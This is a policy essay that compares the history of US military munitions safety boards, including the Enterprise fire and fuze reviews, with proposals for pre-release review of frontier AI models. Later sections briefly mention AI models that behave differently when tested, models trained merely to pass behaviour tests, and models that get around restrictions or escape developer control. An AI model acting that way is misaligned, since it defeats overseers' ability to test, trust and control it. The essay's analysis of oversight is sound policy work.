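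Cox (2019), in *The USS Enterprise (CVAN-65) Conflagration, 14 January 1969*, traces the fire to a "huffer", a small vehicle that starts jet engines, whose exhaust blew onto a Zuni rocket under the wing of a Phantom. The exhaust could reach 590°F at two feet, and 358°F was enough to set off the warhead in about 78 seconds. A junior airman tried to warn the others, but they did not hear or understand him over the jets. The warhead exploded and punctured the aircraft's fuel tanks. About three minutes later, the first of several 500-pound bombs went off in the burning fuel.

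Eighteen explosions killed 28 men, injured 314 and destroyed 15 aircraft. Another account, *The USS ENTERPRISE (CVAN-65) fire and munition explosions*, reports 344 injured and a cost of more than $126 million.

Calling this the board's failure would be harsh. The Zuni was in service before the board existed, and a few months was too little time to re-examine all the fleet's weapons. The huffer was aircraft equipment, so a weapons board might never have looked at it. But design reviewers should find hazards like a warhead that explodes after little more than a minute in hot exhaust.

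Some sailors already knew that exhaust from huffers could heat weapons dangerously. Naval Safety Command's *USS Enterprise (CVAN-65) Fire* describes earlier incidents in which this happened but no one was killed. The crew of another carrier, USS Constellation, had made longer hoses to keep the exhaust away. The Navy made no rule for all its ships until after the fire, when it redesigned the huffer to blow its exhaust upwards. A good system for sharing near misses could have prevented the accident without any review of the rocket.

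The Enterprise lost far fewer men than the Forrestal, where 134 had died 18 months earlier. Cox emphasises training. On the Enterprise, 96% of the crew and 86% of the air wing had taken formal firefighting courses, compared with half the crew and none of the air wing on the Forrestal. Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal Fire* also credits the absence of old, unstable bombs aboard the Enterprise. The board had barely started work, so it deserves little credit for this early improvement.

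### The decades after 1969

Cox calls the Enterprise fire the last major conflagration on an American carrier. The closest later case was on USS Nimitz in May 1981, when a jet landing at night drifted off the centreline and hit a helicopter and several parked aircraft. The Christian Science Monitor's *14 killed as combat plane crash-lands on US carrier* reported 14 deaths and 45 injuries. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2021), the fire that followed set off 20-millimetre cannon ammunition, which sprayed fragments into the men on deck. Rounds that tolerated heat better might have hurt fewer people.

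The Naval History and Heritage Command, the Navy's history office, lists no ordnance explosion among deadly accidents between the end of October 1990 and August 2017, even when accidents with as few as three deaths are included. The accidents it lists for those years are ship collisions, air crashes, a capsized ferry and a ruptured steam valve. The Navy therefore went almost 27 years without a munitions accident that killed three or more of its sailors.

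That record looks better than it would with an earlier starting date, because it excludes the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa, which killed 47 sailors. The list also leaves out the Marine Corps, which lost seven men when a mortar exploded during training in Nevada in 2013.

Accidents unrelated to weapons also became rarer. In 2017, two destroyers collided with merchant ships and 17 sailors died, but the same command's *H-Gram 075* notes that accidents at least as bad as these once happened almost every year. Weapons boards don't prevent collisions, so part of the fall in munitions accidents probably has the same general causes, such as better training and equipment.

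The best public count for the Air Force is old, covering fiscal 1993 to 2002 (U.S. Air Force, 2003). It includes only the most serious class of mishaps, those that killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft or cost at least $1 million. The space, explosives and missiles category averaged 4.4 such mishaps a year and had none in fiscal 2002. It accounted for three of the 1,024 deaths in all Air Force mishaps over the decade.

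Conventional explosives caused only about $1.3 million of the category's $3.98 billion in losses, most of which came from failed space launches. Fifteen of the mishaps involved one type of small pilotless aircraft, which mainly had trouble with its fins. The Air Force credited a "mature system safety approach", strict procedures and an emphasis on prevention, but it did not estimate how much the munitions board had contributed.

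These figures are low by the standards of the 1960s. *Status of the U.S. DoD Munitions Safety Program*, by Robertson, Finnegan and Bigej, reports that the 1965 Bien Hoa disaster killed 34 people. That is 11 times as many as the whole category killed between 1993 and 2002, but comparing one severe accident with one good decade does not establish a trend. The Air Force still publishes yearly counts for flying, most recently in the Air Force Safety Center's *Aviation Class A Mishap Summary* (2026), but no current equivalent for munitions appears to be public.

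### Why quiet years prove little

Suppose that munitions disasters happen independently and at random, on average once every ten years. Two are then expected in 20 years, and the chance of having none at all is:

e^(−2) = about 0.135, or 14%

A service that changed nothing would therefore have about a one in seven chance of going 20 years without such an accident. The next table compares that service with one whose reforms halved the risk.

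| Clear years in a row | Chance if disasters average one in 10 years | Chance if they average one in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 61% |
| 20 | 14% | 37% |
| 30 | 5% | 22% |

Clear years are some evidence that a board has reduced the danger. The probability of 20 clear years is about 0.37 if the board halved the danger and 0.14 if it had no effect. If someone thought these two possibilities equally likely at the start, they should put the chance of the halving at about 73% after 20 clear years (0.37 / (0.37 + 0.14)). But the same years would be equally good evidence for any other reform from the same period.

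The timing of the boards' creation also makes their effect hard to judge. The fires on the Oriskany, the Forrestal and the Enterprise came within 27 months, and the services created the boards around the worst point of that run. After such a run, even a useless reform would probably seem to work. Cox's short list of earlier carrier fires has a 12-year gap between the fire that killed 103 men on USS Bennington in 1954 and the one on the Oriskany, and the Navy had no weapon safety board in those years.

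Robertson and colleagues, who worked for the Pentagon's explosives safety board, wrote that people who work with explosives often ignore or understate the risks at their own base because "an explosion has not occurred here in some time".

Minor accidents are common enough to give better statistics. Kratovil reported that the Navy received 1,192 explosives safety reports in fiscal 1994 and 1,409 in fiscal 1997, an increase of 18%. Most of the events were minor, such as a small explosive device going off while a crew serviced an aircraft. Random variation would typically account for a difference of about 50 between two such years, so an increase of 217 is unlikely to be luck, but it could reflect better reporting rather than more accidents.

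Personnel error caused 40% to 43% of the reported events in each full year. Kratovil did not divide the rest among poor design, bad maintenance and other causes. A breakdown of those causes for weapons designed before and after 1968 would be better evidence of the board's effect on safety than a list of disasters.

### What else changed

In 1967 the Navy set up a formal process for approving the sites of explosives buildings, founded an explosives safety school and extended its explosives inspections to ships. It established the WSESRB in 1968. Because these four reforms began within about a year of one another, accident totals alone cannot separate their effects.

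According to The National Interest's *A U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier's Greatest Fear?*, the Navy trained more of its crews to fight fires and introduced new equipment for flooding a carrier's deck. On air bases, the Bien Hoa disaster led to new rules on how far apart to park aircraft, so that one exploding bomb would be less likely to set off the next aircraft's load. Crews presumably also handled fewer live bombs after the Vietnam War ended, which would have reduced accidents even if the bombs were no safer.

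Less sensitive explosives were another major change, but how the Navy adopted them is awkward for its board. In 1983 the Chief of Naval Operations wanted to know how easily the fleet's munitions could explode in an accident or an attack. *CNO Executive Board (CEB) briefing on the sensitivity of Navy munitions*, a memoir by one of the people who prepared the answer, reports that for many weapons, nobody had ever done critical tests such as heating the munition until it reacted, firing bullets at it, or setting off another one beside it. In some other cases, the Navy had lost the results.

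The board was then 15 years old. The memoir does not specify which weapons lacked which tests, and some of the weapons were older than the board. But the Harpoon and Tomahawk missiles were among the munitions that most needed fixing. Both entered service after 1968, so the board had presumably reviewed them. The board's reviews had clearly not given the Navy complete evidence on how its weapons would behave in a fire.

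The team ranked 15 munitions by how urgently the fleet needed safer versions. Ammunition for the 5-inch gun came first because it was on the most ships and both the shell's explosive and the propellant could detonate. General-purpose bombs came second. In March 1984 the Navy's leaders agreed to a program of "insensitive munitions", provided the weapons lost no performance. These munitions are meant to burn or break up in a fire instead of detonating. Asked where the money would come from, Admiral James Watkins, the Chief of Naval Operations, said that buying two or three fewer aircraft would cover the cost.

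The board could recommend a safer explosive for one missile, but replacing explosives across the fleet required new research and a budget, which Watkins, unlike the board, could provide. The board may still have helped afterwards by checking that new weapons met the tougher tests, though no public data separate its contribution from that of the chemists.

### Designs the boards changed

There are few public examples of a board changing a particular weapon. The fuze board accepted an unusual arming mechanism in the Army's airburst shells only after requiring tests with one of the mechanism's locks removed. Barth reports the chairman's view that fuzes are essential to the safety of soldiers and civilians, but gives no count of rejected designs or prevented accidents.

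The boards' influence is easier to see in the advice they give before a review. Janow told manufacturers in 2011 that the Army's board would not normally accept two locks that both open under launch acceleration, even if they were physically separate, because one hard knock might release both. He also discouraged designs in which the fuze arms on an event inside the munition, such as its fins unfolding, when the fuze could sense an outside condition instead.

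A designer who follows this advice changes the fuze before the first meeting, so no refusal appears in the minutes. A count of rejections would therefore understate the board's effect. But a competent designer might have chosen two different conditions anyway, so the guidance does not prove that the board prevented an accident.

Auditors' reports, an obvious place to look for named cases, mostly address other questions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, assesses the Pentagon's largest weapon programs every year. For its 2026 edition, GAO examined 104 of the costliest, using documents, interviews and a questionnaire to program offices. The assessment focuses on how programs develop products, and a grenade fuze would cost too little to qualify.

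The Pentagon's operational test office may also report safety problems, but its coverage is shrinking. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, reports that the office reduced the number of programs it oversees from 251 to 152. The dropped programs include the one for the Army's new infantry rifle and its companion weapon.

Reports from these offices or the Pentagon's inspector general may name weapons that a safety board delayed, restricted or sent back. No public index of such cases appears to exist, so an outsider cannot work out how often boards take these steps.

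### The missile that exploded off Virginia

On 18 July 2015, the destroyer USS The Sullivans fired a Standard Missile-2 anti-aircraft missile in an exercise off Virginia. The missile exploded just after launch and showered the ship with debris. The Navy said nobody was hurt and the damage was minor, according to WTKR's *USS The Sullivans damaged after missile explodes during test launch* (2015). StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* (2015) put the repairs at about $100,000, attributed the explosion to the rocket motor and found no record of a similar accident.

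According to Australian Defence Magazine's *SM-2 missile explodes on launch, damages US destroyer*, the missile was a Block IIIA, a version that entered service in 1991. The WSESRB was more than 20 years old by then and had presumably reviewed it, but no public document appears to confirm this.

Even if the board approved the missile, the accident does not necessarily mean that its reviewers made a mistake. The motor's propellant may have deteriorated with age, in which case the checks on old stock failed. Or the factory may have made one bad motor. A design flaw that took 24 years to appear would be the clearest failure of the original review. The Navy gave the investigation to the program executive office for its combat systems, which is part of its acquisition organization, and the findings do not appear to be public.

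To limit the danger, Naval Sea Systems Command restricted a number of the older missiles to "Wartime Use Only" within a week, according to NOSINT's *Navy Restricts Use of 'A Number' of SM-2 Missiles* (2015). This was sensible, because even a small chance of an explosion beside the ship is hard to justify in an exercise, but a crew under attack would be in more danger without the missile.

### What review costs

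Reviews take time, money and paperwork, and a board may find a flaw only after it has become expensive to fix. There is little public evidence of how large these burdens are. The services publish deadlines and meeting schedules, but no figures on how many months the boards add to an average program or how much programs spend to satisfy them.

If a missile's guidance computer processes the data that its fuze uses for arming, the computer becomes part of the safety case, and Janow called certifying such computers "expensive and cumbersome". He proposed passing the raw sensor readings to the fuze and letting the fuze's own electronics process them, which he did not think would add much cost or complexity.

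Practitioners tend to reply that late programs cause most of the delay. The Navy's procedures lend this some support, since a program has to request its own review and supply all the data, and so largely controls when the board can start. GAO also describes the Pentagon's general development methods as slow and linear, which suggests that programs would often be slow even without a safety review.

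But most of the people who make this argument work for the boards, and none of them supports it with a record of when programs submitted their data and when the boards answered. The boards' calendars can also make a small delay much longer. In the invented glide bomb program, the Air Force board's calendar turned the supplier's three-week delay into a four-month one.

A rough calculation suggests how effective the Navy's board would have to be to justify its costs. Suppose each of its roughly 55 formal reviews a year adds $500,000 in tests and staff time, a figure invented for the example. The total is $27.5 million a year. The Enterprise fire's $126 million would be about $1.1 billion in today's prices:

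$1.1 billion / $27.5 million = 40

The reviews would pay for themselves if they prevented one such fire every 40 years, even without putting a value on the 28 lives lost. If disasters would otherwise average one every ten years, this would cut their rate by a quarter but raise the chance of 20 years without a disaster only from 14% to 22%. A board could therefore easily be worth its budget without noticeably changing the accident figures.

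The calculation leaves out the harm to troops who go without a weapon while a board considers it, which may be the largest drawback of review. Waiting two months for a better practice bomb does almost no harm, but a ship could be lost if it spends that time without a missile that can stop an incoming attack. No public estimate of this harm appears to exist for any of the three boards.

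## Could boards like these review AI models before release?

AI developers don't need approval from any American body before they release a model. Federal agencies may examine some models first if the developers agree, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Nobody appears to have publicly proposed the weapon safety boards as a template for reviewing AI models, so the case below for copying them is a reconstruction that no advocate has yet had to defend.

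### Who reviews AI models now

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release when developers volunteer them. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have volunteered models since 2024, and many other leading developers later joined them. The institute favours this approach because it needs no new law.

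President Trump ordered a further voluntary arrangement on 2 June 2026 in *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Under the order, the government develops classified tests of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day.) The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", who get early access partly to protect critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

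The administration finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework leaves out open models, whose weights (the numbers a model has learned) anyone can download.

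Some critics think the framework is voluntary only in name. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing that Congress has not authorized. He repeated the charge in October on the law site Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Nobody has shown what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused, though after the action against Anthropic the company could easily have felt it had little choice.

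Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, made almost the opposite complaint, that the order sets up a framework for workable oversight but doesn't make it mandatory. Conner also wants Congress to write binding rules, so the two critics disagree less than it seems.

In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that had four commitments and no dates. On 3 December they agreed on some dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

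| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Create an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

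A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, adds that the controls should keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The pledges remain voluntary. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract with an auditor as late as December 31, and there is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

Illinois has gone further than any other state. Its law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. Neither the developer nor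 the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check companies against their own standards. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass easily. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is no more than 0.2% of the revenue of any company subject to the audits.

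### The boards and the AI arrangements compared

| | Weapon safety boards | June order | September accord | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | A new or changed munition, certain tests, or problems in service | The developer's offer of a model with strong hacking abilities | Nothing public that concerns a particular release | The calendar: one audit a year |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, with waivers | No, though critics dispute this | No | Yes |
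| Who reviews? | A standing panel from the services | Federal agencies | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | An auditor the developer hires |
| Who can stop release? | The Air Force's Chief of Safety, or Army and Navy acquisition officials | Nobody, under the order itself | The company | The developer; the state can seek fines |
| What evidence do reviewers see? | Designs, hazard analyses and test results | The model, under confidentiality rules | Not public | Evidence of compliance; the state gets a redacted report |
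| Are there written standards? | Yes, some with numerical limits | Classified tests and an unpublished framework | The companies' own, due in January 2027 | The developer's own framework |
| Does anyone record dissent? | Yes, in the Air Force and in joint reviews | No public procedure | No public procedure | The auditor reports material deviations |
| Can a model or weapon lose approval after release? | Yes, in the Air Force | No procedure in the order | No public procedure | No approval to lose, but developers must report serious incidents |

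The boards' advantage is clearest in their standards. A fuze maker has to meet limits that other engineers wrote, while an Illinois AI developer helps set the standards for its own audit. The developer also chooses its auditor, whereas a weapon program cannot switch to a more lenient safety board. Illinois bars fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer.

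Acquisition officials can overrule the Navy and Army boards, so the contrast in power to stop a release is smaller than the boards' reputation suggests. But those officials must sign to accept the remaining danger. Neither the accord's published commitments nor the main duties in the Illinois law include an equivalent requirement.

The government's one known forced withdrawal of an AI model did not follow any of these procedures. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action against Anthropic arbitrary, because it apparently followed Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards and was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. The Air Force's process for decertifying a bomb is slow, but a program office knows who will decide and what it must do to regain the certificate.

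### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, came closer than most outsiders to the access a weapon board has. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the team's size as the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

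METR's team interviewed about 15 employees and saw staff surveys, figures on computing power and performance data for unreleased models. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like", which is compatible with these limits, since few employees of a large company can look at everything.

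METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Different analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast. Outsiders can't properly check which analysis is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

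The agreement between METR and Anthropic limited the harm from the redactions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether the findings depended on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes it harder for readers to accept METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence themselves.

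The weapon boards publish even less than METR does, but the people who vote on a bomb, and the general who decides, receive the full study. Anthropic sees everything and makes the release decision, METR sees a good deal, and no outsider with power over the release is entitled to see any of it. A board of officials with the right clearances could read the material that Anthropic wants to keep from its competitors. This would not increase public trust, but the reviewers could argue about the same data.

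METR has also used its freedom to disagree. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, citing, among other problems, a staff survey with too few participants and overly coarse questions. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These reviews resemble an Air Force minority report, except that they are public and that METR, unlike an Air Force board member, has no vote.

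### Two accounts of the dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

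The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both may be partly right, since a researcher can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still pass on something that company policy forbids. A precise written rule on what staff may tell outside reviewers would have marked the limit for the three beforehand, and given them a defence if they were doing their job.

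This kind of dispute is less likely in weapon programs. A contractor cannot keep any part of a fuze's mechanism from the reviewers, so an engineer who explains it to a cleared reviewer is doing what the review requires. The equivalent for an AI company would be a standing list of material that reviewers are entitled to see and staff are free to discuss with them.

Whistleblower laws protect only some of the disclosures a reviewer needs. From January 2027, Illinois will protect employees who handle serious safety risks from retaliation if they disclose information that they reasonably believe shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says these protections are stronger than California's and that New York's law has none. But most of the information a reviewer needs is routine.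 An employee who explains to METR how a monitoring system works may reveal no specific danger, and so might not be protected.

The boards offer little help with protecting reviewers who object. A minority report records an objection, but it doesn't necessarily protect the person who wrote it.

### The case for copying the boards

The argument for an AI safety board needs five premises:

1. A developer in a hurry has reasons to overlook or play down a model's dangers.
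2. Reviewers who do not answer to the people releasing the model can find some of those dangers, if they see the evidence.
3. It is cheaper and safer to fix a model before release than afterwards.
4. Developers will not reliably submit to such a review, or act on it, unless someone can make them.
5. The harm that the review prevents is greater than the harm from delay.

If all five are true, the government should set up a standing body that examines frontier models before release and can hold them back or make a named person sign to accept the remaining risk.

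The Forrestal fire is good evidence that people in a hurry can persuade themselves to skip a precaution. METR's disagreements with Anthropic show that a developer and an outside reviewer can read the same evidence differently, but not that commercial pressure was the reason. They are stronger evidence that outside reviewers find problems, because a small METR team found faults in a risk assessment that Anthropic had considered good enough to issue. However, Anthropic had invited METR in, and a developer that wanted to hide something might have given it less access.

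The June withdrawal shows why it is better to act before release. According to Transformer, acting against a model after its deployment created uncertainty and disruption for customers everywhere. The argument is stronger for open models. The Air Force can find its bombs and stop crews from loading them, but the developer of an open model cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

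The need to compel developers by law is less clear. Anthropic gave METR access without a law requiring it, and the accord has produced dates for hiring auditors. But a company can withdraw a voluntary offer when the findings become inconvenient, and the signatories have agreed only to "aim" for a board committee meeting.

The comparison of harms is the weakest premise. The drawbacks and benefits of weapon reviews are already uncertain, and the value of a safer AI model is even harder to measure. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a four-month wait for the next board meeting would now delay as much progress as an eight-month wait would have before. Faster progress also means that each new model differs more from the last, so more could go unnoticed without a review.

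### No agreed criteria, and no failure probabilities

An AI board would have no equivalent of the fuze standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. A writer at Semafor made a similar point about the secret federal framework, comparing the state of AI testing with that of aviation in the 1920s.

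Even the fuze limit of one in a million would mean something different for AI. Suppose one model handles a billion requests a day and does something dangerous in one of every million:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 dangerous responses a day

To bring this down to one every 1,000 days, the failure rate would have to be one in a trillion. Redington thought fuze calculations that rely on smaller probabilities missed the point.

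AI models are easier to test than fuzes in one respect. The three million failure-free trials that would be impractical for a fuze are feasible for a program that answers automated questions. The hard part is choosing the questions. Three million harmless ones would prove very little, because malicious users will search for the rare request that gets past the safeguards. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is in a test.

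A board can start with design rules instead of probabilities. The Army's fuze board assumes that software will fail and checks whether the hardware still keeps the explosive safe. An AI board could assume that a model will try to misuse every password and tool it has, then check whether the surrounding controls would stop it. Engineers can inspect an access limit much more easily than they can predict a model's behaviour.

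This works for a model that acts inside a company's computer system. It works badly when the answer itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen, because no control outside the model remains once the user has read it. It also fails for open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's controls.

The fuze engineers built their standard over decades. An AI board might develop its criteria the same way, but Cotra's argument suggests that the board should publish much more of its evidence than the weapon boards do, so that other researchers can challenge its methods.

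### Too many possible uses

A board certifies a munition for a known purpose and known conditions, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot list all the model's uses in advance. The same model might write a school play and operate a company's payment system.

A board could still consider only a few kinds of harm, as the weapon boards do. Illinois has a comparable definition of catastrophic risk, which covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

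This definition makes the task manageable, but the job is still very different from a fuze review. The weapon boards look for possible accidents, whereas someone who asks a model to help make a nerve agent is using it deliberately, and a model that helps may be working exactly as that person wants. Weapon reviewers have no tested method for this, because the armed services deal with the misuse of munitions through guards, training and military law. Their methods are better suited to the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

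A board could also approve a model for only some uses. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners resembled the limited approval that the Army's fuze board gave to XTEND's arming device. Such limits are realistic when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can see who is using it.

### No common commander

An Air Force bomb program and the board that reviews it answer to the same secretary, who can order the program to wait for the board's review. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such official above them, so a board could not refuse a private company's release unless a law gave it that power. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory permits in June without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress.

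Congress could pass such a law, but copying the boards' procedures into it would be risky. The Air Force has published no way for programs to appeal a refused flight test, and most findings stay secret. This may be acceptable inside one organisation, but applied to private companies it would let officials block a product without explaining themselves in court. Conner warns that an administration could favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a new model before an election. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, likewise predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power.

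In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but thinks any licensing system should include free speech protections anyway. Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, review by judges and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. These protections would make an AI board slower and more public than the NNMSB, but they are probably justified because the board would have power over private companies.

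The government could also start with the models it buys. It has a common commander for those and can refuse to use any model that has not passed review. Companies seeking government contracts would have a reason to cooperate, but a model sold only to the public would not need to pass review.

### Who would do the reviewing?

Few people understand frontier models well enough to find their faults, and many of them work for the companies that make them. METR's study of Anthropic gives an idea of the labour involved:

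2.5 people × 11 weeks = 27.5 person-weeks

If a board did work on that scale four times a year at each of the accord's six signatories, it would need 660 person-weeks a year, or about 14 people working 46 weeks each. But METR studied only how fast AI was speeding up research. A board that also examined hacking, biological weapons and loss of control might need several times as many people, with training in different fields.

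Fuze reviewers had the same problem and solved it by accepting people from the weapons laboratories. An AI board could borrow engineers from one developer to review another's model, but companies would object to showing a rival's engineers anything valuable. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, which would exclude many former employees unless they sold their shares.

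MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois left about a year and a half between signing its law and starting the audits, which gives the field time to train auditors. A federal board could also phase in its work, perhaps beginning with one hazard. It might also pay for a permanent technical staff, like the engineers at Eglin, so that reviews would not depend on who was available.

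### Models change too often

Boards approve a particular version of a weapon, but developers keep adjusting their models after the main training. Tech Policy Press points out that fine-tuning and other late steps that take little computing power can change what a model can do without pushing it over a computing-power threshold.

If a developer updated its model every two weeks and a board took 30 days to review each version, the board would usually have two or three versions under review at once, and the developer would replace each one before its review was finished. Reviewing every update in full would be unworkable at that pace.

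Weapon reviewers avoid this by asking whether a change affects safety, and they give many changes only a light check. Similarly, an AI board might find that only three of the 26 updates were significant and fully review those. Illinois already requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model.

The developer should not be the only judge of which changes are significant. An engineer can usually trace the effects of a small change to a fuze circuit on a diagram, but a modest amount of extra training might unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The board would need a standard set of tests for every version, with a full review if the results changed too much. This is probably the most workable reply, because developers can run such tests automatically and send the results to the board.

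### Danger before release

A review just before release would come too late for some hazards. The Air Force board reviews live munitions before their first flight test for the same reason. An AI developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it. The America First Policy Institute calls such models "undisclosed" and considers them a loophole in national security policy. It estimates that in early 2026 they were about two months ahead of the most capable public models.

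The June order does not close this loophole, because its 30-day period ends when the model is released to other trusted partners. By then the model may already be writing code, running experiments and operating parts of the developer's network. If it tends to get around restrictions, it could do harm there before the release.

Other arrangements do cover AI use inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered 16 February to 16 March, and the companies took part voluntarily. Illinois will require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But officials will read the company's own assessment,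 possibly weeks after its staff began using the model.

The Air Force board has no authority over tests that contractors run with their own facilities and staff. The closest match in AI is a company trying out a new model in its own offices, so a board that copied the Air Force's rules would not review those trials. The exemption is reasonable for a bomb on a fenced range, because the fragments only travel so far, but a model connected to the internet has no such limit. An AI board would therefore need to approve that connection, much as the Air Force board approves a first live flight.
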